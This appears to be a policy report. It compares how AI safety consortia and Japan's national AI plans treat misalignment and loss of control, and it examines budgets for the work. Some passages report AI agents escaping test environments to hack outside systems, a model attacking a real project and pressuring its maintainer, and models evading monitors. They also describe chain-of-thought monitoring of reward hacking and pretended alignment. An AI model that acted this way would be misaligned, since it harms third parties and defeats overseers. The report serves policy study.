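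Frontria's membership and business model together therefore explain its scope fairly well, even if nobody decided to neglect loss of control. But Fujitsu's history would also lead us to expect this scope, so we can't tell from this case whether the scope reflects what the members wanted or what Fujitsu, as founder, already had to offer.

If this explanation is right, the scope might change as members adopt agents. A bank that lets an agent make payments could lose its own money if the agent makes a mistake, and it can estimate how much. Demand for access limits and stop functions should therefore grow, even if members never become interested in loss of control as a danger to society. Companies in the Coalition for Secure AI have already moved partly in this direction.

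### The Coalition for Secure AI turns to agents

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) has a much narrower charter than Frontria. It covers attacks on AI systems and leaves out misinformation, which is Frontria's main focus. It also excludes the use of models to write malware or phishing messages from the coalition's scope, so CoSAI does not address how a model responds to an attacker who asks for them. One of its workstreams does, however, help defenders prepare for attackers who use AI.

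By July 2025 the coalition had more than 45 partner organisations (OASIS, *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary*, 2025). Meta joined as a premier sponsor in February 2026, when the sponsors also included the security firms Snyk, Trend Micro and Zscaler (OASIS, 2026). The sponsors fund the project's operations. Several of them sell security products or cloud services, so shared guidance on securing AI helps create demand for what they sell.

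The coalition began with three workstreams: the software supply chain, preparing defenders, and the governance of security risks. In the first, "provenance" refers to models rather than photographs. It means a record of who trained a model, how they handled the training, and whether anybody has tampered with the model since.

CoSAI has since added a fourth workstream, on secure design for agentic systems. Its contributors revise the list of threats to consider when software can act by itself, and they write design patterns for such software. In May 2026 the coalition released two research papers, introduced in *Coalition for Secure AI Unveils New Agentic Identity and Security Research* (2026). In August it published an article called "Treat Your Agent Like an Insider Threat", which argues for sandboxing, or running software in a closed environment (CoSAI, 2026).

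An insider threat is someone with legitimate access who does harm, so comparing agents to insider threats brings the coalition close to addressing loss of control. A good sandbox limits the damage whether an attacker has hijacked the agent or the agent has picked up a bad goal in training. The coalition can therefore help with misaligned agents without adding misalignment to its charter. Sandboxing helps less against a highly capable agent that looks for a way out, because the sandbox's builders must have anticipated every exit.

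### Benchmarks, open models and company procedures

The AI Alliance, which IBM and Meta launched in December 2023, promotes open AI development. Its Japan chapter started with IBM, Red Hat, NEC, Panasonic, Mitsubishi Electric and four other members, including the National Institute of Informatics. The chapter promises in its mission statement to improve "safety, security and trust", but its two areas of work are AI for Japanese language and culture and AI for industry. The first covers evaluation and the second aims at reliable systems for factories and ships. Both are useful for safety, but neither addresses a particular hazard. The worldwide alliance has a separate effort on trust and safety evaluations.

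MLCommons, an engineering consortium best known for measuring the speed of AI hardware, has gone much further with a test. In December 2024 it released AILuminate, a benchmark that sends a chatbot thousands of prompts and grades how often it gives an unacceptable answer. The benchmark covers twelve hazards:

- violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes and child sexual exploitation
- weapons of mass destruction, and suicide and self-harm
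- hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property
- sexual content, and unqualified advice on subjects such as medicine or law

MLCommons keeps half of the prompts secret so that developers cannot simply train a model to pass. A model gets the top grade if fewer than 0.1% of its answers are unacceptable. Companies that buy chatbots can use the grades to compare suppliers, which is a large part of the benchmark's appeal. The twelve hazards do not include general disinformation, misalignment or loss of control. Misalignment and loss of control would be hard to add in this format, because one answer to one prompt reveals little about what an agent would do over several hours with access to a server.

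Japan's own benchmark project, JAI-Trust, which the national institute's director addressed in May 2026, has begun work on agents. Its subgroup on security and agents includes researchers from the telecommunications company KDDI and the startup SherLOCK. *セキュリティ_エージェントモデル分科会の取り組み（エージェント）* (大塚, 築地 and 長谷川, 2026) reports that the subgroup reviewed foreign benchmarks, sorted their data by a widely used list of security risks for language models, translated test sets into Japanese and tried them on real models. The members see this as practice for building their own Japanese data. They also point out that an agent can become a capable malicious actor, so tests need to simulate the setting where it will work.

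The project's definitions fit some alignment failures poorly. 大塚 (2026), in *JAI-Trust*, distinguishes safety, which covers accidents and unintended defects, from security, which covers deliberate attacks. Alignment goes under safety, next to hallucinations. This suits the coin-seeking agent, which was only mistaken, but is a worse fit for a model that conceals what it has done, because nobody attacked it and its behaviour isn't random. A tester looking for accidental failures may rerun the same task many times, but one who suspects concealment has to check the model's account against other evidence.

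Japan's AI Governance Association, a group of companies that began in 2023, approaches AI safety through management. In its self-assessment, a company answers questions about its policies, its responsibilities and how it deals with risk. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the self-assessment covers the organisation and leaves each company to identify the hazards. The answers could mention fairness, security or a rogue agent, but no test of a model depends on them.

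### The Frontier Model Forum's members do train such models

If members' products shape a consortium's scope, a consortium of frontier developers should cover loss of control. The Frontier Model Forum had six members in 2026: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under its membership rules, applicants must show that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a release, and they must commit to funding the forum's work for at least three years.

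The forum does not publish individual fees. Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives operating revenue of $2 million for fiscal year 2024 and $3 million for 2025. If fees were the only revenue and the six companies paid equally, each contributed $500,000 in 2025, which is very little for companies of that size.

The Frontier Model Forum's stated focus is on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and on advanced cyber threats, but its workstream on frontier frameworks also covers misalignment. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, its June 2025 report, lists three domains on which members' safety frameworks are converging. The third, "advanced autonomous behavior", includes systems that pursue objectives they picked up during training and systems that improve themselves faster than anyone can govern them.

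The report also explains how a risk qualifies for these frameworks. It should meet four conditions:

- The model makes the danger worse than existing tools such as search engines do.
- The harm could be severe and widespread.
- There is a believable path to it, even if it is unlikely.
- It could happen too fast to correct, or be irreversible.

Most hiring bias and most disinformation would fail the last condition. The forum's stated rule therefore excludes Frontria's main subject, though a critic could object that damage to public trust may also be hard to reverse.

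A framework then sets two thresholds. Once a model reaches the first, an ability that could enable extreme harm, the company examines it more closely and adds safeguards. The second determines whether the model with its safeguards is safe enough to release or train further. For biological weapons, the first threshold might be the knowledge of a doctoral graduate. The forum concedes that there are no established methods for assessing autonomous behaviour, so companies have much less basis for setting the equivalent threshold for it.

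Members also have some choice over which domains they cover. The report finds that every member's framework covers at least two of the three, so a company could include weapons and cyber-attacks and leave out autonomy. Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, did this. Its second, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, includes loss of control as one of three domains for catastrophic outcomes.

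A company can include a danger in its framework without being able to deal with it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that measures against loss of control were "vastly underdeveloped" and that most companies described open research questions instead. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) covers both misalignment and misuse, and acknowledges that it is an open question whether current methods can reliably solve some of the central difficulties, including which goals a model learns and whether it keeps them.

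### What the forum publishes and pays for

Judging by its publications, the Frontier Model Forum focuses mostly on misuse and security. The forum's *Publications* lists eighteen issue briefs from October 2023 to July 2026. Going by their titles, five are about biology, four are about cyber defence or the security of AI systems, and one covers multilingual tests for both weapons and cyber risks. Seven cover general topics such as thresholds and red-teaming, and only one is mainly about misaligned behaviour.

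The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Chain of Thought Monitorability* covers monitoring a model's chain of thought. Developers have already used it to catch reward hacking and models that only pretended to share their developers' aims. The forum recommends that companies publish tests of how readable the reasoning is. It also asks them, other things being equal, to avoid training models to make their reasoning look good, because a model might then learn to hide what it is doing. The forum warns that monitoring will miss harm that doesn't require complicated reasoning.

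It also declines to recommend that companies publish the reasoning, on the grounds that publicity would pressure them to tidy it up. The argument has merit, but it also suits firms that want to keep the reasoning from competitors.

In March 2025, the members also agreed to exchange information about flaws in models, threats from attackers, and "capabilities of concern", among which the forum lists model autonomy. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, reports that the first year led to security improvements at member firms and to resources against misuse. It mentions no comparable result for autonomy. The forum argues in the same brief that near misses often belong in voluntary exchanges like this one, not in mandatory reports to governments. Companies do speak more freely when regulators aren't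 included, but under that arrangement a safety institute might never hear about a model that deceived its developer and was caught in time.

The forum's grants are the strongest evidence of its concern with misalignment. Its founding members and several philanthropists set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023. The first twelve grant recipients received $4 million in total, and their projects included work on identifying deceptive behaviour by AI systems. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names eleven more recipients, who received over $5 million. Most of their projects concern biology or cyber-attacks. But Apollo Research is building monitors for "scheming", in which an agent secretly works against the people it is supposed to serve, and another grant funds research on overseeing networks of agents. The annual report also lists synthetic content among the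 risks this second round addresses, although none of the eleven project titles mentions it.

Later in 2026 the forum released a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which are tricks that get past a model's safeguards. Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that the scale scores each one on what an attacker gains, how widely it works, and how easy it is to use and discover. Officers of five member companies praised the scale. It is in every member's interest because it helps them decide which jailbreaks to fix first without having to reveal much about their next models.

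The forum's example therefore partly supports the business-model explanation. Companies that train frontier models put misalignment and loss of control in scope, while Frontria's members did not. But they wrote far more about biology and cyber-attacks, where they could borrow established expertise and agree on a measure. Membership seems to decide which dangers a consortium recognises, but the state of the science has more influence on how much progress it makes. Self-interest may also play a part, because a good test for loss of control could force a member to hold back its best product, whereas most jailbreaks can be patched.

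Google, Meta and Microsoft belong to both the forum and CoSAI, and an Anthropic employee co-chairs CoSAI's technical committee. These companies know about misalignment and fund research on it elsewhere, so a division of labour explains its absence from CoSAI's charter better than what the members sell does.

### The consortia on the five-step scale

The AI Governance Association has no row in the table because it assesses companies' procedures rather than particular hazards. The column on false content covers disinformation and the provenance of text, images and recordings. MLCommons is graded on its benchmarks, including a later one that measures how well models withstand jailbreaks.

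| Consortium | Attacks on AI systems | False content | Misalignment | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontria | Assigned | Assigned | Absent | Absent |
| Coalition for Secure AI | Funded | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| AI Alliance, Japan chapter | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| MLCommons | Given a definition or test | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Frontier Model Forum | Funded | Named | Funded | Named |

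Frontria's two grades are based on its community groups. The state contract on disinformation funds Fujitsu's project, not the consortium. The Frontier Model Forum is graded "funded" for misalignment because of the grants on deception and scheming, which were partly funded by philanthropists. It would also be graded "funded" for loss of control if the grant for overseeing networks of agents counted, but the forum has no workstream on loss of control and says it has no settled way to test for it.

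## 2026: autonomous AI attacks and revised plans

Until 2026, nearly all the evidence on loss of control came from laboratory experiments. Officials who left the subject out of a charter or work plan could point out that nothing similar had happened outside the laboratory. Then AI systems under test attacked people and organisations outside the tests. Japan's government issued three versions of its national AI plan between December 2025 and July 2026, so readers can check what changed and which events could have caused the changes.

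### From April to July

From April 2026, the hacking ability of Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, caused alarm. The obvious danger was misuse, since an attacker with such a model might find software weaknesses faster than developers could fix them. In July an OpenAI model left its test environment. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report, wrote in December that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

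Also in July, a cyber test at Britain's AI Security Institute went wrong when Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and pressured its maintainer. The model had internet access during the test, and its cyber safeguards were off. The institute says no harm resulted.

The possibility that the model mistook a real project for part of the exercise is a poor explanation for the attack. UK AISI tested it by replaying the scenario and described the results in an October report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, and when staff asked the model separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also stated more often that they were in a test, so it is hard to tell how much their behaviour had really improved.

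Bengio and colleagues set three conditions for loss of control: capability, opportunity and propensity. The April alarm was about capability. The British test provided an opportunity, and the model showed a propensity. The July incidents involved real targets, but neither is known to have left a system running with no clear way to regain control, so they are still only partial examples of loss of control.

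### Three versions of Japan's plan

Japan's Cabinet approved the first *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2025) on 23 December 2025, under an AI law passed that year. The government released a draft revision, also titled *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2026), on 19 June 2026. The Cabinet approved the final text on 14 July, according to MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026). The government's English translation is *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (Japan's Cabinet Office, 2026).

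All three versions sort risks into technical, social and national security risks. The table follows the English translations.

| | First plan, December 2025 | Draft, June 2026 | Second plan, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical risks | Misjudgements, hallucinations, inappropriate output | Large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions | As in the draft |
| Social risks | Discrimination and bias, criminal use, excessive dependence, violations of privacy and intellectual property, environmental burdens, false information | Unclear responsibility, effects on employment | As in the draft |
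| National security risks | Cyberattacks | Autonomous cyberattacks | As in the draft |
| Recent problems | Deepfakes | Violations of portrait rights and copyright, effects on human relationships, excessive dependence | As in the draft, plus unauthorised use of voices |
| Crimes to prepare for | Cyberattacks, fraud | Cyberattacks, fraud, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons | As in the draft |

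In December the government was mostly worried about chatbots making mistakes or criminals misusing them. By June it was worried about agents, which act through other software and can cause one failure after another. The change is sensible and came quickly for a national plan.

The revised list of social risks no longer includes discrimination and bias. The Japanese government made this change without comment, whereas a British minister announced that Britain's national institute would stop focusing on bias. The Japanese omission is weaker evidence of a shift away from bias, because the lists only give examples and the second plan still calls for fairness when officials use AI.

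None of the three lists includes a system that pursues a goal nobody gave it. The nearest entry is "chains of malfunctions". The Japanese word for malfunction, *fuguai*, is an everyday term for a fault or bug, and the model in the British test was not faulty in that sense. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, so a broad reading of the entry could include it. But an official planning next year's work from this list would more likely think of a payment system that crashes and causes other systems to crash.

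"Autonomous cyberattacks" sounds closer to what happened in July. The government describes agents that find weaknesses in a system, plan an attack, carry it out and revise it, and doesn't specify here whether anyone ordered the attack. But the measures that follow deal with cyberattacks "that maliciously use AI", which implies a malicious person. Their wording therefore leaves out an agent that attacks a stranger's system without anyone wanting it to, even though such an agent fits the government's description of the risk.

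The July incidents did not change the plan's list of technical, social and security risks, which the government had written by 19 June and kept unchanged in the final version. The government drafted the revision with Claude Mythos in mind, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026), so the only event that clearly influenced the plan was the alarm about what attackers could do with a model.

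Japan was already treating AI safety as a cybersecurity matter before any of these events. In the first plan, the government described both the safety of AI systems and defence against attackers who use AI as "new cybersecurity challenges".

### What "AI control functions" means in Japanese

In an item on false information in the English version of the second plan, the government promises to support technologies that identify AI-generated content, along with "AI control functions". The phrase could suggest work on keeping AI systems under human control.

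The Japanese text gives little support for that reading. The phrase is *AI no seigyo kinō tō*, roughly "control functions of AI and so on". *Seigyo* is the ordinary engineering word for control, and it also appears in *seigyo funō*, "uncontrollable". But the sentence begins with its purpose, which is to respond to false information from the misuse of generative AI.

The same phrase was in the first plan, where a footnote in the Cabinet Office's Japanese text gives two examples, watermarks on AI-generated content and tools that help people check afterwards whether something is genuine. The government reworded the footnote in 2026. In the Japanese text of the second plan that went to the government's AI headquarters before approval, the two examples illustrate technologies for identifying AI content, so "control functions" has no example.

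The most likely meaning is a set of features that restrict or mark what a generator produces. The choice of ministries supports this. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications leads the item with help from the education and economy ministries, and the government does not mention a role for J-AISI.

The second plan also uses "control functions" in a broader sense that does not appear in the first. Under "technical responses", the government wants standards for designing such functions into AI models, and evaluations based on those standards. Such a standard could require a working stop function or a test of whether a model tries to get around one, but it could equally require a filter for offensive answers. Elsewhere, the government's example of a technical control is "guardrails", which usually means limits on what a model will accept or produce.

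The government comes closest to addressing human control of AI in a footnote on responsibility. The footnote describes three arrangements: people take part directly in a task, people supervise while the AI carries it out, or people use AI as a tool and keep the initiative. The government presents these as ideas under discussion and does not choose among them.

The English translation contains neither "loss of control" nor "misalignment", and the Japanese passages on risk and governance don't contain *seigyo funō* or an equivalent. On the five-step scale, loss of control is therefore "absent" from the first plan and at best "named" in the second, based on the general phrase about control functions and the footnote on human roles.

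The English translation also uses "safety and security" for two different Japanese phrases. The government wants control, management and policies that lead to *anzen* and *anshin*, safety and peace of mind. It also wants J-AISI to write guidelines that ensure safety and security, and here the Japanese text uses the English loanword for security. A reader of the English version cannot tell that only J-AISI's guidelines are about security in the technical sense.

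### Five days of public comments

The government accepted comments on the draft from 19 to 23 June and received 8,774, all but 153 of them from individuals. The Cabinet Office's summary contains 24 representative comments with official replies.

One comment changed the plan's term for AI agents. Throughout the governance section of the Japanese draft, Japan's Cabinet Office had called them *jiritsu kōdō-gata AI*, "autonomously acting AI". A commenter objected that this made it sound as if people would leave decisions entirely to the AI, when "agentic" should mean acting on a person's behalf and according to that person's intentions. The government replied that it had wanted a term people would understand intuitively, but it accepted the point and switched to a Japanese version of "agentic AI".

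The commenter was right about what developers intend. But in the British test, the model acted against someone its testers did not want to attack, and "autonomously acting" would have described that rather well. The change replaced a term that drew attention to what an agent might do by itself with one that emphasises service to a user, though it removed no duty or test.

This change does not appear in the English versions, because the English draft already used "agentic AI". The English translation also changed "high-performance AI" in June to "highly capable frontier AI" in July, although the Japanese term, *kōseinō AI*, stayed the same.

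Several commenters asked about human oversight. One wanted the government to define how often and at what points a person must be involved, and to explain how that can work with agents that are meant to act on their own. Another pointed out that agents decide and act in chains, and that several agents working together create different risks from a single agent. The government agreed that oversight should depend on the risk and promised to consider the comments in later guidelines.

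Performers and other creators who complained about AI imitations of their work and voices got a firmer answer. The government promised guidelines on when imitating a voice breaks the law, and the final plan contains a measure on this that was not in the June draft. The comments may not have caused the addition, but voice actors are an identifiable group who can describe the harm and demand a remedy, unlike the people who might one day suffer from an uncontrolled AI system.

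None of the 24 published comments raises the issue of loss of control. This is weak evidence about public opinion, because the government published fewer than 0.3% of the comments it received.

One commenter asked what "trustworthy AI" meant. The government answered that it is AI people can use with confidence because somebody has dealt with its risks. It added that new risks may appear, and that society's tolerance of risk and the meaning of the term may change. The definition could therefore expand to include loss of control, but it gives an evaluator nothing to measure. SC 42's definition at least requires a system to meet expectations "in a verifiable way".

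### J-AISI's new duties

In the first plan, the government wanted J-AISI at the centre of a system for evaluating the safety of models, their wider "appropriateness" and their security. The second plan is much more specific. J-AISI is to:

- write guidelines on safety and security for people who develop or use AI, including agents
- evaluate frontier models "from the perspective of deterring events that threaten national security"
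- collect information on the cybersecurity performance of models and evaluate it
- collect and share international information on weaknesses in AI systems and on incidents
- help write international standards

The government also wants J-AISI to lead the development of broader technical capabilities, including ways to trace what AI systems have done and to share information in a crisis. Ministries are supposed to use its evaluations to improve their own rules and operations. Those evaluations could therefore matter more than a voluntary checklist, but the government has not explained how this would work.

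J-AISI's duty on national security is broad enough to cover loss of control. A model that escaped from a test and attacked a power company would threaten national security, whatever the cause. But "cybersecurity performance" is the only model property that the government names in this list for J-AISI to evaluate. Evaluators with limited time will probably start there, and the quickest way to get a result is to give a model hacking tasks and count how many it completes.

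The duty to collect incident reports may be more useful for understanding loss of control than the duty to test. If developers and foreign institutes tell J-AISI about models that left test environments, its staff can learn from cases they could never safely reproduce. How much they learn depends on what counts as an incident. If analysts record what an agent was trying to do as well as the weakness that let it out, they will have evidence about its propensities and not just a list of software faults.

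Twelve ministries and agencies share responsibility for the plan's main cybersecurity measure, which builds on a package called Project YATA-Shield. They are to warn operators of critical infrastructure, starting with sectors such as finance, help software companies find weaknesses early, and use frontier AI to inspect important government systems. No measure in the plan assigns any ministry to deal with misaligned AI systems.

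J-AISI's evaluation guide of 7 July, published a week before the Cabinet approved the plan, treats uncontrolled behaviour as a separate problem. It defines misalignment and includes checks on stopping an agent. The Cabinet left the problem out of its instructions for the coming year. That omission may not last long, because the government intends to revise the plan about once a year and replaced the first version after less than seven months.

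Japan also wants to host an AI summit "at an early date" and to lead international discussions on governing frontier AI. The summit's agenda would show whether Japanese officials now see the July incidents as more than a cybersecurity matter.

### The European Commission's questions

In Europe, the question is whether the incidents broke a law. By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported, citing Euronews. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into both companies as soon as that month.

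Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption puts such tests outside the Commission's authority. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions.

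If an agent escapes a closed environment and breaks into a company's server, the developer can argue that it was running a laboratory test and that "real-world testing" means a planned trial, such as letting a hospital try out a diagnostic tool. The Commission can answer that the server was real and that its owner never agreed to take part. Both readings are plausible, and the answer may depend on details such as whether the developer had already released the model or an earlier version of it.

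The purpose of the law also supports both readings. If the exemption covers escapes, regulators have no say over a model while its safeguards may be incomplete or deliberately switched off. If it does not, a company that tests its models thoroughly and reports what goes wrong may face an investigation that a less careful competitor avoids. The Commission could reduce that problem by focusing on how well a company contained its test and how quickly it reported the failure, and by not penalising it for discovering that a model behaves badly.

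The legal basis for any investigation will also show how the Commission classifies the incidents. Under the Act, providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect their models with adequate cybersecurity. A case about poor containment of a test environment would fall most naturally under cybersecurity, while one about a model's tendency to attack outsiders would fall under risk assessment, where the code of practice already requires providers to consider loss of control. The reported questions cover both containment and testing, so the Commission could still choose either classification.

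### A control problem or a cybersecurity problem?

UK AISI recognised the July test as a failure of alignment and used the word "alignment" in the title of its report. It asked both why the model attacked and how the test environment let it. Anthropic called its assessment of the same incident an "alignment assessment" and described the conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty". Neither classification was inevitable, because UK AISI has "security" in its name and Anthropic had a commercial interest in blaming the test environment.

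In December, UK AISI reported that recent models, when told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, more often evaded a monitor that tracked only their actions. The result measures ability and not willingness, because the models were following instructions, but it bears directly on whether people could catch an agent that escaped without being told to.

Japan's Cabinet recorded autonomous attacks as a cybersecurity problem. That may still protect people fairly well. A hospital that repairs a weakness in its network is safer from a criminal, a criminal's AI agent and an agent that has escaped from a test, and its staff can make the repair without knowing why someone might attack. Cybersecurity agencies also have emergency contacts, established ways of sharing warnings and years of practice handling incidents, all of which a new office for loss of control would have to build.

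Testing models for hacking ability also helps governments monitor the risk of losing control of them. Casper and Mindermann include cyberattacks among the capabilities a system could use to undermine human control, so a government that measures hacking ability will know when that part of the danger has grown. Better containment gives a system less opportunity to use such capabilities. Cybersecurity work therefore addresses two of the three conditions that Bengio and colleagues describe.

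It does little about the third, the propensity, and this gap matters more as governments give AI systems greater access. The Japanese government plans to let frontier models inspect critical official systems for weaknesses. A cybersecurity evaluation might show a ministry choosing a model for this job that one finds nine out of ten planted flaws. The ministry would also want to know how often that model goes beyond the systems it has permission to inspect.

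That is harder to measure. If a model strays in one run out of 1,000, a tester who does 20 runs has only about a 2% chance of seeing it. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, the tester needs about 3,000 runs (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). These figures assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as in real use, which the British replays give some reason to doubt.

A rate of one in 1,000 would matter in daily use. About 180,000 Japanese government employees already have access to the state's AI platform, and the government plans to add agents to it. If each employee gave an agent one task a day, about 180 agents would stray every day. Most would probably do nothing worse than open the wrong file, and access limits like those J-AISI recommends would stop many of them. The rate is invented, but someone has to measure the real one before the ministry can decide how much access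 to allow. J-AISI could do so under its existing duty to evaluate frontier models for national security, without waiting for the Cabinet to add loss of control to the plan.

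## Money, staff and the test for crowding out

Measuring how often a model oversteps its permissions could take thousands of test runs, and people have to design them and read the results. Japan's AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) had about 30 people in March 2026, and the government has since given it several new duties. If those people spend the year measuring how well models can hack, tests of control may have to wait. Critics who believe that work on security and content authenticity has displaced work on control have something like this in mind. But a small budget for control does not by itself show that anyone moved money away from it.

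### What would count as crowding out

Crowding out means that money, staff or attention went to one concern because somebody took it from another, or kept it from another. Three kinds of record could show it:

- **A transfer.** A ministry moves four engineers from a team that studies deceptive models to one that detects deepfakes.
- **A refusal.** A committee turns down a proposed test for loss of control and gives lack of room as its reason.
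- **A shift within a shared budget.** Spending on authenticity grows while spending on control shrinks, and both come out of the same sum.

Budget shifts are easy to misread. Take an invented institute that spends 10 million in its first year, with two possible versions of its second:

| | Year 1 | Year 2, same total | Year 2, larger total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content authenticity | 2 million | 4 million | 7 million |
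| Control | 3 million | 1 million | 3 million |
| Everything else | 5 million | 5 million | 5 million |
| Control's share | 30% | 10% | 20% |

If total funding stays the same, control research loses exactly what authenticity research gains. If the total grows by 5 million, control's share falls by a third, but its researchers have as much money as before. They could complain only if the extra 5 million would otherwise have gone to them. Even when the total stays the same, the shift proves little on its own, because a control project may have ended on schedule. An investigator would want a memo or a rejected proposal that connects control's loss to authenticity's gain.

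Crowding out did not cause every gap. The European Commission never included loss of control in its request for standards on high-risk systems, and the Coalition for Secure AI leaves misalignment to other bodies.

### Headcounts and budgets

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) estimates that UK AISI has about 200 staff and that the American institute and the EU's AI Office have about 60 each. Japan's first AI plan, from December 2025, promised to roughly double J-AISI's size immediately, which would make it about as large as the American institute if that estimate is right.

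이데일리's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 '6명'* (2026) puts the number of AI safety evaluators at 200 in Britain, 34 in the United States and six in South Korea. The British figure matches J-AISI's estimate of the British institute's total staff, so the newspaper probably compared six technical evaluators in South Korea with the entire staff of the British institute. The two American figures may differ for a similar reason, or people may have left between March and September.

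Budgets are harder to compare than headcounts. The British and American totals below are the 2024 figures that Araujo and colleagues collected, and neither separates control from other work.

Two international funds each have a single subject. When the network of institutes began in November 2024, its American hosts announced the first of these funds, more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) pledged $3.8 million, the Knight Foundation $3 million, South Korea $1.8 million a year for four years, Australia about $1.4 million a year, and the Omidyar Network $1 million. These pledges add up to $11 million only if South Korea and Australia are counted for a single year, and including all four South Korean years would bring the total to about $16.4 million. The USAID pledge is the most doubtful, because it also covered wider work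 on responsible AI in poorer countries and the Trump administration closed the agency in 2025.

UK AISI leads the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on keeping AI systems to their intended goals. It started in July 2025 with more than £15 million (about $20 million at the time) from the British government and partners, including Canada's institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. That was nearly twice the total announced for synthetic content. The two funds had mostly different donors, so money for one is unlikely to have reduced money for the other.

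| Body or programme | Staff or money | Date | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-AISI | About 30 people | March 2026 | All staff, with a plan to double |
| UK AISI | About 200 people | March 2026 | All staff, J-AISI's estimate |
| UK AISI | £100 million | October 2024 | Funding until 2030 |
| American institute | About 60 people | March 2026 | All staff, J-AISI's estimate |
| American institute | 34 people | September 2026 | Evaluation staff |
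| American institute | $10 million | October 2024 | Funding for 2024/2025 |
| EU AI Office | About 60 people | March 2026 | J-AISI's estimate |
| South Korea's institute | 6 people | September 2026 | Technical evaluators only |
| Synthetic-content pledges | More than $11 million | November 2024 | Research, with some wider aid work |
| Alignment Project | More than £15 million | July 2025 | Research grants on alignment |
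| NEDO project on AI safety | About 1.4 billion yen | Fiscal 2025 | One year of research |
| Japan's cybersecurity reserve | 10 billion yen | November 2026 | Government systems and equipment |
| South Korea's science ministry, AI safety and trust | Under 30 billion won | Planned for 2027 | A ministry-wide category |

### Seven yen to one

On 6 November 2026 Japan's government took 10 billion yen from its reserve funds to spend on cybersecurity, according to News On Japan's *Japan Approves 10 Billion Yen in Emergency Cybersecurity Funding*. The money will pay for finding weaknesses in the computer systems of public bodies and for buying better security equipment. NEDO, the government agency that funds industrial research, budgeted about 1.4 billion yen in 2025, about a seventh of that amount, for a project to support the Japan AI Safety Institute with research on AI safety.

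The ratio is rough because the two budgets pay for different things. A ministry's new firewall counts as cybersecurity even if it has nothing to do with AI. The research project lasted a year, while the equipment may last several. The sums also come from different fiscal years, and neither covers all of Japan's spending on its subject. NEDO (2026), for example, advertised prizes of 70, 50 and 30 million yen for the three best entries on finding and reducing the safety risks of generative AI. Adding those 150 million yen to the research budget lowers the ratio to about 6.5.

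A better ratio still wouldn't show crowding out. For that, a ministry would have to have asked for money to study control and been refused because the money had gone to cybersecurity. A reserve fund would be a reasonable place to look for such a refusal, because money spent on one request can't be spent on another. News On Japan's account mentions no competing request.

Spending on more capable AI competes with safety for public money far more than security spending does. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026) reports that Japan has committed up to 1 trillion yen over five years to a foundation model from a SoftBank-led consortium. The first instalment, 387.3 billion yen in fiscal 2026, is about 277 times the budget of the NEDO safety project.

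### What Japan's safety research paid for

Researchers on NEDO's project were to develop a "yardstick" for the safety of data, models and whole systems, try out evaluation methods on at least five products for daily life, and write guidelines that could contribute to international standards. AIST, the public research institute behind Japan's AI quality guidelines, did much of the work with two companies, Citadel AI and Corpy.

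The project's main results appeared on 28 May 2026. PR Times' *An AI Safety Foundation to Support Safe Collaboration Between Humans and AI* (2026) describes five of them:

- a quality guideline for models that read both images and text, with case studies on captions, crumbling infrastructure and content moderation
- a practical guide for companies, and a chatbot that explains administrative procedures to foreigners and others who need help with the language
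- a procedure for testing generative AI alongside the management standard ISO/IEC 42001
- design advice for cases where a doctor and an AI system disagree about a medical image
- a dataset for testing systems that watch over people in homes and care facilities, including falls that are hard to record in real life

All five are useful, and people could be hurt if nobody did this work, but none is about a system that pursues its own goal or resists being stopped. Most of the 1.4 billion yen went to work on the kind of product quality that AIST had been studying since 2018, so the total is a poor measure of Japan's spending on control.

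The label "AI safety" covers even more elsewhere in the same government programme, which helps bring research into practical use. The Cabinet Office (内閣府) grouped NEDO's project with others on support for disaster victims, medical language models, accidents in public infrastructure, and labour-saving AI for offshore fish farms. J-AISI's director advised on the whole group. An estimate of Japan's AI safety spending based on the group's budgets would therefore include money for fish-farm AI.

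NEDO also funds Fujitsu's research on disinformation, but through a separate economic security programme, so a larger grant for detecting fakes would not automatically reduce the money for safety research. NEDO's selection criteria for the safety project included whether the proposed budget overlapped with other work. This helps avoid paying twice, but it can leave a gap if officials wrongly assume that another programme covers a subject.

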